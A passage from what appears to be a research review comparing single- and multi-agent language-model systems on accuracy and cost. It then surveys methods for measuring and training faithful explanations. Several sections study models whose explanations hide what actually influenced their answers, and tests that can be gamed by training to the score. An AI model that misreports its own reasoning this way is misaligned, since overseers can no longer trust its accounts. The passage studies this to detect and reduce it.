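| LLM-Debate | 74.69 | 32,987 | 1.39 |
| Jarvis | 69.32 | 8,654 | 0.36 |
| CAMEL | 68.59 | 7,725 | 0.33 |
| AutoGen | 67.89 | 11,635 | 0.49 |

EvoAgent, which repeatedly revises its agents' prompts, was the only multi-agent system to beat the single agent overall. Nearly two thirds of its net gain came from one reasoning benchmark, BBH, where the score rose from 78.3 to 94.6 percent. Without BBH, its lead would have been about 1.2 points instead of 3.05.

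Fu and colleagues gave the systems the same limits on steps within each run of the basic agent, but a multi-agent system could run that agent several times, so the total budgets were not equal. The single agent might have closed some of the gap with 27 percent more tokens. The ranking also depended on the task. On GAIA, a set of 165 research tasks that require tools, Jarvis scored 46.7 percent and used fewer tokens than the single agent, which scored 37.6 percent. When Fu and colleagues repeated the GAIA test with Qwen3-32B, the single agent beat all six multi-agent systems.

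This work did not score explanations, but it did compare initial and final answers. On 371 mathematics problems from a ChatEval run, the system changed 36 correct initial answers to wrong ones and corrected only 6. In some cases, the agents' messages still contained the correct answer, but the final output did not. A transcript of those messages would be a poor explanation of the output even if each agent had described its own reasoning faithfully.

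*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) isolated the effect of communication more carefully. The study ran teams of ten identical agents for three rounds, followed by a vote. In one condition, the agents read one another's rationales before revising their answers, and in the other, each agent revised alone. The teams answered school mathematics questions with unusually large numbers (GSM-Hard) and difficult science, logic and accounting questions (MMLU-Hard).

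| Questions and model | One answer (%) | Revising alone (%) | Debate (%) | Tokens, revising alone | Tokens, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 61.0 | 58.8 | 5,396 | 18,240 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 48.3 | 20.7 | 10,707 | 23,816 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 41.0 | 39.3 | 5,335 | 17,809 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 66.7 | 60.7 | 6,170 | 17,401 |
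| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 65.3 | 62.0 | 12,831 | 28,631 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 47.7 | 45.0 | 7,009 | 18,723 |

On GSM-Hard, Qwen was more than twice as accurate with debate as with a single answer, but agents that revised alone did slightly better than debate with less than a third of the tokens. Accuracy was higher still, at 63.2 percent, when the agents read rationales about unrelated problems. The improvement over a single answer is therefore no evidence that the peers' arguments helped. For Llama, the differences between debate and revising alone were not statistically significant, and all three models are small.

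Most of the extra cost came from input tokens. On GSM-Hard, debate raised Qwen's input from 3,060 to 15,812 tokens per problem but its output only from 2,336 to 2,428. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, debate uses 3.4 times as many tokens but costs only 1.9 times as much. The overhead also depends on the baseline. The Grounded Debate Protocol added only about 9 percent, but its baseline was a debate in which the agents already read one another's output.

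Bertalanič and Fortuna also tried a single agent with ten times the usual output allowance. They report that it matched or beat debate with far fewer tokens, which is true in four of the six rows. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen scored 66.7 percent with 619 tokens, but on GSM-Hard it scored 43.5 percent, well below debate's 58.8. The agents used far less than the allowance, so this was not an equal-budget comparison either.

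### Ratings, money and delay

Two studies of practical systems measured both text quality and cost. In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance*, Kim, Lee and Cheon (2026) tested their system on 120 Korean queries that each combined two to four requests. A user might ask whether their blood pressure has risen, whether that is worrying and what to change in their diet. The multi-agent version ran a specialist agent for each request and merged the results.

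| Measure | One agent | Several agents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge's score (out of 2) | 1.695 | 1.797 | 1.06 |
| Answers with a critical failure | 18 of 120 | 16 of 120 | 0.89 |
| Cost per query | $0.0095 | $0.0193 | 2.02 |
| Total delay (seconds) | 14.7 | 19.2 | 1.31 |
| Answer length (characters) | 435 | 583 | 1.34 |

Three other LLM judges also favoured the multi-agent answers. All four judges gave them higher scores for usefulness, consistency and covering every request, but only one found a significant improvement in numerical accuracy or in evidence support.

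The baseline was weak because the "single agent" chose one of the user's requests and ran only the specialist for that request, although the queries needed 2.3 specialists on average. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of running specialists for all the requests instead of one. A fairer baseline would have been one agent told to answer the whole query, with access to the same documents and twice the budget.

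Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, made a closer comparison of single-agent and multi-agent systems at Westermo, a Swedish maker of network equipment. When an overnight product test fails there, engineers search logs from several devices for the cause. One version of the system used a single agent for this job, and the other divided it among an orchestrator and four subagents. Both used GPT-5.4 and had access to the same data. Each version ran 30 times on each of two real failures.

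The single agent took about 40 seconds per report and cost 0.75 Swedish kronor (about $0.07), while the multi-agent version took about 130 seconds and cost 1.5 to 1.75 kronor (about $0.15). Total token counts did not reflect this difference in cost. The single agent used more tokens, but many were cached input, which is text the provider had already processed and charged less to reuse. The multi-agent version used more full-price input and output.

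For each of two failures, six practitioners rated one report from the single-agent version and one from the multi-agent version on perceived correctness, reasoning, realism of the fix, clarity, usefulness and trust. The single-agent report had the higher median on all six criteria for the first failure, and the multi-agent report did for the second. On usefulness, the single agent led by 1.5 points for the first failure and trailed by 2 for the second. This reversal may reflect which reports the practitioners happened to receive, since they rated only one per version for each failure. Most of the practitioners saw no systematic difference between the two versions.

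Neither study tested faithfulness. The health judges checked answers against a user's records, which measures correctness and evidence support. The Westermo reports included a "Reasoning Steps" section, but nobody altered a log entry that a report had cited to see whether the diagnosis changed. The practitioners rated how convincing the diagnoses were, with no independently established cause to compare them with.

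They did point out a cost that token counts don't include. A plausible but wrong diagnosis could steer an engineer away from the real fault, even after the engineer had put the report aside. If an engineer's time costs $60 an hour, five seconds of it is worth more than the eight-cent difference between the versions. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) lists the cost of reviewing and redoing work as something to weigh against the time a system saves.

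### Is a longer explanation a better one?

Length confounds these comparisons because multi-agent systems often write more, and raters may prefer longer text regardless of content. In the health study, two of the developer's employees, who did not know which system wrote each answer, preferred the multi-agent answer in 66.7 and 68.3 percent of pairs. Among the 22 pairs whose lengths differed by no more than 15 percent, the figures fell to 59.1 and 50.0 percent. With so few pairs, this drop could be due to chance, but length may explain much of the preference.

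Matching answer lengths can also remove a real benefit. An answer to three requests usually needs more room than an answer to one, so some of the extra text may make the answer better. In a cleaner test, researchers would ask the single agent for answers as long as the multi-agent ones and count how many requests each answer covered. If raters still preferred the multi-agent answers, length alone could not explain the preference.

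Length can also distort faithfulness scores. A longer explanation is more likely to mention the real cause somewhere, which helps it on a hint test. A score based on the share of correct claims can instead be higher for an explanation with only a few simple claims, because it has fewer chances to be wrong. Kim, Mun and colleagues therefore recommend reading their faithfulness score together with a score for how informative the explanation is.

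### Scoring faithfulness and efficiency together

A short explanation is not necessarily an efficient one, according to Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*. They score a single model's chain of thought on both faithfulness and efficiency. A language model first maps which earlier steps each step logically needs. The researchers then estimate how strongly the original model depended on the earlier text when it wrote each step, by comparing its word probabilities with and without that text. If *D* is the total dependence across the whole chain, then

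$$\text{unfaithfulness} = \frac{D_{\text{unsupported}}}{D}, \qquad \text{inefficiency} = \frac{D_{\text{off-path}}}{D}$$

The unsupported part is a step's dependence on earlier text that it does not logically need. The off-path part is the dependence of steps that never contribute to the answer.

Suppose a model finding the perimeter of the triangle from the earlier example also works out its area. If the total dependence is 10 units and 3 belong to the area calculation, inefficiency is 30 percent. If 2 of the 10 units come from text the steps did not need, unfaithfulness is 20 percent. A long aside adds little to the inefficiency score if the model hardly drew on its earlier reasoning to write it.

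The scores mostly moved as expected. For Qwen3-30B on mathematics problems, an instruction to avoid redundant reasoning cut inefficiency from 35.6 to 17.7 percent, while total tokens fell by only a fifth. When the prompt included an endorsement of an answer and an instruction not to mention it, unfaithfulness at the answer step rose from 3.1 to 5.0 percent. This tests faithfulness more narrowly than an intervention on a multi-agent system's final report would, because it covers only the model's dependence on its own earlier steps.

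Neither score was strongly or consistently related to whether the answer was right. Accuracy therefore cannot be used to measure how faithful an explanation is, and a low token count does not show that the reasoning was efficient.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a developer has tested two systems and obtained these results:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 84% |
| Explanations that pass a faithfulness test | 60% | 50% |
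| Cost per query | $0.01 | $0.03 |

If correctness and faithfulness are independent, the share of queries that get a correct and faithfully explained answer is the product of the two rates. That is 0.80 × 0.60 = 48 percent for A and 0.84 × 0.50 = 42 percent for B. The cost of each such answer is

$$\frac{0.01}{0.48} \approx \$0.021 \quad \text{for A}, \qquad \frac{0.03}{0.42} \approx \$0.071 \quad \text{for B}$$

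B charges three times as much per query but about 3.4 times as much per answer of this kind.

Independence is only an assumption, however. If *a* is the accuracy and *f* is the share of faithful explanations, the joint rate *j* can lie anywhere in the range

$$\max(0,\ a+f-1) \le j \le \min(a, f)$$

Between 40 and 60 percent of A's answers are successful, compared with 34 to 50 percent of B's. A is cheaper throughout these ranges, since it costs at most $0.025 per successful answer and B costs at least $0.060. But B could produce more successful answers if nearly all of its faithful explanations came with right answers and many of A's came with wrong ones.

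Existing evidence does not settle whether the share of answers that are both correct and faithfully explained is higher or lower than the product of the two separate rates. In the labelled chains that Angdembay and colleagues analysed, unfaithfulness was concentrated among wrong answers, which would push the joint rate above the product. Liu and colleagues, using a different measure, found no consistent relationship. The developer therefore has to score correctness and faithfulness on the same queries and count how many pass both. This takes a fairly large sample, because even with 500 queries per system, a measured rate of 48 percent has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so a 6-point gap between the systems could still be due to chance.

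B also costs three times as much as A, so for the same $0.03 the developer could run A three times and take a majority vote. On yes-or-no questions with independent errors, the vote would be right 89.6 percent of the time, more often than B. Real errors overlap, so the gain would be smaller. The developer would also have to test the explanations again, because one run's rationale does not fully explain a vote.

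### One number or several?

Cost per successful answer is a sensible summary when someone can identify and discard the failures, for example when collecting checked examples for training. But the $0.021 figure leaves out the consequences of failures for a user who receives every answer without knowing which explanations are faithful.

Suppose each wrong answer causes $1 of damage. A then costs $0.01 + 0.20 × $1 = $0.21 per query on average, and B costs $0.03 + 0.16 × $1 = $0.19, so B is better. If each unfaithful explanation also causes more than 20 cents of damage, A is better. A bank that must give customers the real reasons for its refusals might put that damage much higher than a student checking homework would.

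Published scores contain similar choices. *Loyal Agents* trains agents with the reward

$$R = -1 + 1.5D + 0.5F$$

where *D* is 1 for the right decision and 0 otherwise, and *F* is evidence support from 0 to 1. A right decision with no support earns 0.5, while a wrong decision with perfect support earns −0.5. In *The Cost of Knowing* (2026), the Q-Score subtracts a weighted cost from a weighted score for factual consistency, and the user of the system is supposed to choose the weights. It measures cost relative to a competitor, so the same system can score differently against different opponents.

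When users disagree about the weights, or nobody knows them, a Pareto comparison is better. It rejects a system only if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. It keeps both A and B, because B is more accurate and A is cheaper and more often faithful. In the results from Fu and colleagues, the single agent is more accurate than ChatEval and LLM-Debate and uses fewer tokens, and Jarvis has the same two advantages over AutoGen. That leaves EvoAgent, the single agent, Jarvis and CAMEL as reasonable choices at different token budgets.

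The result of a comparison depends on its tasks and measures. ChatEval scored 85.3 percent on following detailed instructions, against 63.1 percent for the single agent, so a developer who needed only that ability could reasonably pay for ChatEval. Adding a faithfulness score could likewise justify choosing a system that had been rejected on accuracy and token use alone.

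## Can a system be built or trained to explain itself faithfully?

Measuring faithfulness helps a developer choose between systems, but it doesn't improve any of them. Researchers have tried to improve it in three ways. Some let a checkable procedure make the decision, so that a language model only has to put it into words. Some run experiments on the system and write the explanation from the results. Others train a model to give more faithful explanations. (Rereading the documents in every round, as Shin's method does, aims at evidence support instead.)

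### Letting a solver make the decision

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, which decides whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. A language model translates the trial's criteria and the patient's record into logical statements. An SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all hold at once, then makes the decision. If $\varphi$ stands for the trial's requirements and $S$ for the facts about the patient,

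$$\text{the patient is eligible} \iff \varphi \wedge S \text{ can be satisfied}$$

Suppose a trial requires patients to be at least 18, have stage IV cancer and not take blood thinners. A patient's record describes a 62-year-old with stage III cancer and doesn't mention blood thinners. The language model marks the age and stage as observed. For the missing fact, it applies a policy set in advance, such as treating an unmentioned drug as not taken, and marks the value as imputed. If no policy applies, the value stays unresolved.

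The solver finds that the patient's cancer stage contradicts the requirement and returns "ineligible". It then searches for the pivotal conditions, the smallest set of patient facts that would have to change to reverse the decision. Here the only one is the cancer stage. A language model then writes up the decision, the assumptions and the pivotal conditions, but cannot change the decision.

Within the logical representation, changing the pivotal conditions always reverses the decision. To test the whole system on ordinary text, the researchers had GPT-5 edit the records of rejected patients so that the stated reasons no longer applied, used a separate GPT-5 call to discard bad edits, and ran each system again. A clinician then checked a sample of the edits, and the researchers used the results to adjust the rates.

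| System | Rejections reversed (%) | Adjusted rate (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERDICT | 84.3 | 80.9 | 56.0–95.0 |
| Chain of thought, GPT-4.1 | 65.0 | 72.7 | 65.0–82.3 |
| TrialGPT | 61.1 | 55.3 | 41.4–61.4 |
| Single prompt, asked to list every change needed | 57.7 | 55.8 | 44.1–66.9 |
| Single prompt | 48.9 | 51.4 | 39.8–67.9 |

VERDICT did best, but its lead over the chain-of-thought system is uncertain. Its interval is wide because the clinician accepted only 7 of the 15 edited records checked for it.

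The test is also harder for the other systems, because they can fail it with an explanation that is incomplete but not false. If a patient fails two criteria and a system truthfully names only one, fixing that one will not reverse the rejection. VERDICT avoids this problem because its pivotal conditions must be enough to reverse the decision. Incomplete lists probably don't explain the whole gap, though, since asking a language model to list every necessary change raised its rate by only 9 points.

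### Errors before and after the solver

The solver's guarantee covers only how it processed the statements it received. An LLM judge rated 94.3 percent of VERDICT's translations of 348 criteria fully correct. In at least four of the 40 trials, the translation also left out part of a numerical range, for example by turning "aged 18 to 65" into "at least 18".

The researchers also traced the causes of all 59 disagreements between VERDICT and the labels of a 363-case benchmark. Ten came from mistranslated criteria, and 31 came from filling in missing information differently from the benchmark. Those 31 are not necessarily mistakes, because clinics can reasonably choose different policies for missing information. VERDICT records which values it assumed.

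A bias in the translation would be harder to find. Suppose the language model is more likely to read an ambiguous symptom as absent when the patient comes from a certain postcode. The solver would give the absent symptom as the reason for rejecting the patient. Editing the record to state the symptom clearly would reverse the decision, so VERDICT would pass its own test even though the postcode had determined the outcome. Jacovi and Goldberg found the same problem in systems where one component selects what the next one reads. A tester could look for the bias by changing only the postcode and comparing the extracted facts, but the published evaluation does not include this test.

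The final wording can also mislead. One published VERDICT rationale, for a 10-year-old boy with symptoms of sleep apnea, lists as met the requirement of a "stable medical history with no change in medications affecting sleepiness". Three of the comparison systems reported that the record doesn't mention this, and VERDICT's rationale later includes a request for the clinic to confirm any change in medication. The model may have extracted the fact wrongly or worded an assumption as an observation. The rationale doesn't show which happened, although the stored representation should.

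A clinician on the research team compared anonymized rationales and preferred VERDICT's to those of another system, ZSPM, in 13 of 16 cases, with three ties. Like other ratings, this preference doesn't measure faithfulness. The researchers warn that a formal trace may make reviewers less careful about the extracted facts, where most of the remaining risk lies.

### Building an explanation from verified steps

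*VACS* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) applies formal checks to a group of language-model agents. Four agents work on each problem, with prompts that emphasize rigour, efficiency, safety or a general approach. When an agent proposes a reasoning step, a verifier checks it against formal rules, such as a rule against contradicting an established fact. If the step fails, the system substitutes a similar step that passes, or the agent abstains.

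The system then chooses an answer by a weighted vote with additional constraints. An agent's weight depends partly on its past accuracy and on how closely its priorities match the group's. After the vote, VACS estimates which verified steps most affected the decision and builds the explanation from them, using either a template or a language model.

Verifying a step shows that it obeys the rules, but not that it influenced the vote. The voting formula includes the agents' answers but not their individual reasoning steps, so VACS has to approximate each step's influence mathematically.

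VACS was more accurate than the best alternative on all three sets of problems, by 1.0 point in mathematics, 3.6 in medicine and 8.0 in cybersecurity. It also received a perfect faithfulness score of 1.00. However, in the mathematics experiments the score remained at 1.00 when Zhang and colleagues removed the step checks or replaced the consensus method with a majority vote. The score fell only when they removed the explanation component, which reduced it to zero, so it is weak evidence of the quality of the explanations.

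Their intervention tests are more informative. These tests disturbed the steps each kind of explanation cited, measured how much of the group's lead for its answer disappeared, and scored whether those steps were necessary for the decision.

| Explanation | Expert rating (1–5) | Loss of lead (0–1) | Necessity (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random steps | 1.9 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Trace from the verifier alone | 3.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
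| Steps chosen by estimated influence alone | 3.2 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| VACS | 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.16 |

Experts rated VACS highest, but on these two measures its cited steps mattered little more than random ones. It did somewhat better on another test, which deletes steps progressively. The verifier's trace was rated much lower but had by far the largest effect on the decision. That may be simply because it contains more steps, but the result is another reason not to measure faithfulness by ratings.

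Zhang and colleagues describe the system as a proof of concept and do not claim that its explanations reveal the models' internal computations.

### Writing the explanation from simulated experiments

An explainer can also test possible causes before it writes about them. In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026) do this with AXIS, a system they first described in 2025. It explains the behaviour of interacting simulated vehicles. The vehicles run on conventional planning programs, and the only language model is the one that explains them.

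A user might ask why vehicle 0 moved into the left lane. The language model receives a description of the scene and can have the simulator remove a vehicle, add one, make one act differently, or report what one was doing. The model writes a provisional explanation after each experiment and a final one after at most ten rounds. In one example, it removes vehicle 1, and vehicle 0 no longer changes lanes. It then makes vehicle 0 stay in its lane with vehicle 1 present, which is slower and less safe. The model concludes that vehicle 1 had cut in and would have slowed vehicle 0 down.

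Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on ten driving scenarios with five language models. Claude 3.5, acting as the judge, compared each explanation with one written by the researchers and scored its correctness from 1 to 5. According to the 2025 version of the paper, the judge also used the explanations to predict a vehicle's goal and next action, choosing from four options. This prediction task resembles a simulatability test. The table compares each model's explanations with and without AXIS.

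| Model | Correctness | Goals predicted (%) | Actions predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59 → 73 | 59 → 73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50 → 73 | 59 → 45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45 → 64 | 27 → 64 |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55 → 68 | 59 → 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50 → 50 | 59 → 50 |

Correctness rose for every model. Goal prediction improved for four of the five, while the results for action prediction were mixed. Without an explanation, the judge correctly predicted 56 percent of goals and 53 percent of actions, so some explanations didn't help it. Most of the percentages have a standard error of about 10 points, which makes many of the individual changes uncertain.

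Gyevnár and colleagues also selected explanations in a way that favours AXIS. For each question, they reported the explanation from the round the judge scored highest for correctness and user preference combined. The models ran about five rounds on average, and picking the best of five noisy scores raises the reported average even if the experiments don't improve the explanations. A user would receive the final explanation, which could be worse than an earlier one. In some runs, Llama tested an irrelevant vehicle and then based its next explanation entirely on that result.

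An explanation built this way can include only causes that the model tests. When another vehicle behaved irrationally, the models mostly ignored this and never tried making a vehicle act irrationally. They also failed to identify the influence of hidden vehicles, although the prompt mentioned that there might be some. Removing one vehicle at a time would also miss cases where either of two vehicles alone was enough to cause the lane change, just as removing one agent at a time fails to explain a unanimous vote.

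The same approach could work for language-model agents, which can serve as their own simulator. In the three-agent claim check, a writer agent could correct the date, run the vote again and see the verdict change before writing its report. It would then have good evidence against blaming the source. But it would have to repeat each experiment several times to allow for randomness.

### Narratives of a predictive model's feature scores

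The experiments can also come from an existing explanation method. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) uses language-model agents to turn SHAP scores into readable text. SHAP uses Shapley values to divide a prediction among the input features. A random forest, a conventional statistical model, makes the predictions, such as whether a student will pass an exam.

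One agent, the Narrator, describes the four most important features. A second agent extracts each feature's rank, direction of influence and value from the text, and a program compares these with the table of SHAP scores. The Narrator then corrects any errors. A narrative is "faithful" in He and Martens's sense if it matches the table, which is different from matching the process inside the random forest. They assume that the SHAP scores are faithful to that process.

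With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this two-agent design reduced the number of narratives with errors from 30 out of 100 to 3. When a critic that gave specific instructions for corrections was added, 9 had errors, or 8 if a simple program wrote the instructions. An agent that suggested ways to improve the text's flow made the feature ranking less accurate on four of the five datasets, probably because rearranging sentences can change which feature seems most important.

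He and Martens chose to start with the worst of four sets of narratives, which left more room for improvement. The checking agent both guided the revisions and scored the results, so errors it consistently missed would stay in the text and be left out of the final count.

The check doesn't cover every claim in the narratives, either. One narrative attributes a predicted exam failure partly to the student's five past failures, which is a claim about the SHAP scores. It then adds that many failures indicate low engagement with education. The SHAP table contains nothing about engagement, so the language model supplied that reason. The narrative can count as fully "faithful" even if that reason is false.

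### Training a model to mention what influenced it

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) turned a hint test into a training reward. They inserted a word or a suggested answer into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. One question was why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. If inserting "secretly" changes the answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", a faithful explanation should mention that word.

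Let $I$ be 1 if the insertion changed the answer and 0 otherwise, and let $M$ be 1 if the explanation mentions it and 0 otherwise. The reward for each explanation is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } M = I \\ 0 & \text{if } M \neq I \end{cases}$$

The model therefore does worse if it hides an influence or mentions one that made no difference. GPT-5 mini often did the latter in Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

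The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and measured the correlation between $M$ and $I$ on test sets in which half of the insertions had changed the answer. Before training, the correlation was near zero. Training on suggested answers raised it to 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen, while training on random words raised it to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. A correlation of 0.664 means the model handles about 83 percent of insertions correctly, if it is equally accurate on influential and irrelevant ones.

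Performance could look much worse in ordinary use, because most details in a prompt don't change the answer. If only 5 percent of the details had an effect, and the model still correctly identified 83 percent of those that did and 83 percent of those that didn't, only about one in five of the influences it mentioned would be real.

Cheah and colleagues also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models learned to do this but still didn't mention the influence in their explanations, so recognising an influence and disclosing it are separate skills. (For suggested answers, the paper gives identical correlations for this training and for the reward-based training, so one pair of figures may be a reporting error.)

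The learned behaviour carried over to new sets of questions, but hardly to new kinds of influence. Llama trained on random words reached a correlation of only 0.178 when tested on suggested answers. Training Llama on suggested answers did not transfer to random words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction.

The results also call for caution because the researchers determined only once, before training, which insertions changed the model's answers. Those answers may have shifted during training, which could have made some labels wrong. The program that detected mentions looked for forms of the inserted word, so it could miss a paraphrase. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, especially when they left out the insertion. This reduces false mentions but may leave readers with less information. The researchers found no sign that the models copied large parts of the question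 to make sure they mentioned the right word.

### Does training on one test improve the others?

*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FaithMATE, a framework for testing whether a model can be trained to explain itself faithfully. The model writes several chains of thought for a question, and one faithfulness test ranks them. The researchers then train the model to prefer the best-ranked chain and check whether it also does better on other faithfulness tests.

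They trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of reasoning questions. Four of the tests alter the chain of thought by cutting it short, adding a mistake, replacing it with filler or paraphrasing it. Another test, following Tutek and colleagues, makes the model unlearn a step.

| Trained on | Evaluated on | Comparisons that improved |
|---|---|---|
| A test that alters the text | Unlearning | 40 of 48 |
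| Unlearning | Tests based on the text or input | 47 of 55 |
| A test that alters the text | The other tests that alter the text | 96 of 144 |

If a change had been equally likely to help or harm, about 72 of the 144 comparisons in the last row would have improved, so gains on one text-altering test are only a weak guide to gains on another. This may be partly because a model scores well on the mistake test if its answer changes with the text, but scores well on the paraphrase test if its answer stays the same.

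Unlearning was the more reliable training target, but these counts don't show how much the scores improved. On one dataset, training directly on the unlearning test raised the score on that test by only about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sun and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is not a single objective and that evaluations should use several tests.

Training a model to pass a test may make the test less useful. Hsia and colleagues raised a comprehensiveness score without improving the explanations, and training could have a similar effect less obviously. For example, training a model to depend on every reasoning step would raise its score on a step-deletion test, but in the data Angdembay and colleagues analysed, the chains labelled unfaithful tended to score higher.

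Such training can also change how the model decides instead of how well it describes its decisions. If a model solves easy problems without using its written steps, a developer can train it to depend on them. That may help a supervisor who reads the steps, but the steps may still omit important influences. A sensible precaution is to exclude some kinds of influence from the training data and test on those. By that standard, a correlation of 0.178 on suggested answers is more useful to a developer than one of 0.664.

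### Which methods have been tried on groups of LLM agents?

Most of these studies do not explain a decision that several language-model agents reached together.

| Work | What made the decision | What wrote the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| VERDICT | A solver, using facts that a language model extracted | A language model |
| VACS | Four language-model agents and a weighted consensus | A template or a language model |
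| AXIS | Planning programs in several vehicles | One language model |
| He and Martens | A random forest | Two to four language-model agents |
| Cheah and colleagues | One language model | The same model |
| FaithMATE | One language model | The same model |

VERDICT is a pipeline of language-model calls with different roles, but the calls don't debate or vote. Only VACS explains a joint decision by language-model agents, and its four agents differed because the researchers gave them different priorities.

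The training methods could extend to debates. A researcher could treat a peer's message as the inserted cue and reward an agent for crediting the message only if removing it changes the agent's answer. Because agents often change their answers when asked again, each reward would require several runs with and without the message. Even then, the training would improve only each agent's explanation of its own answer. A writer agent that reports on the vote would also need access to the votes and a separate test of whether its report describes them correctly.
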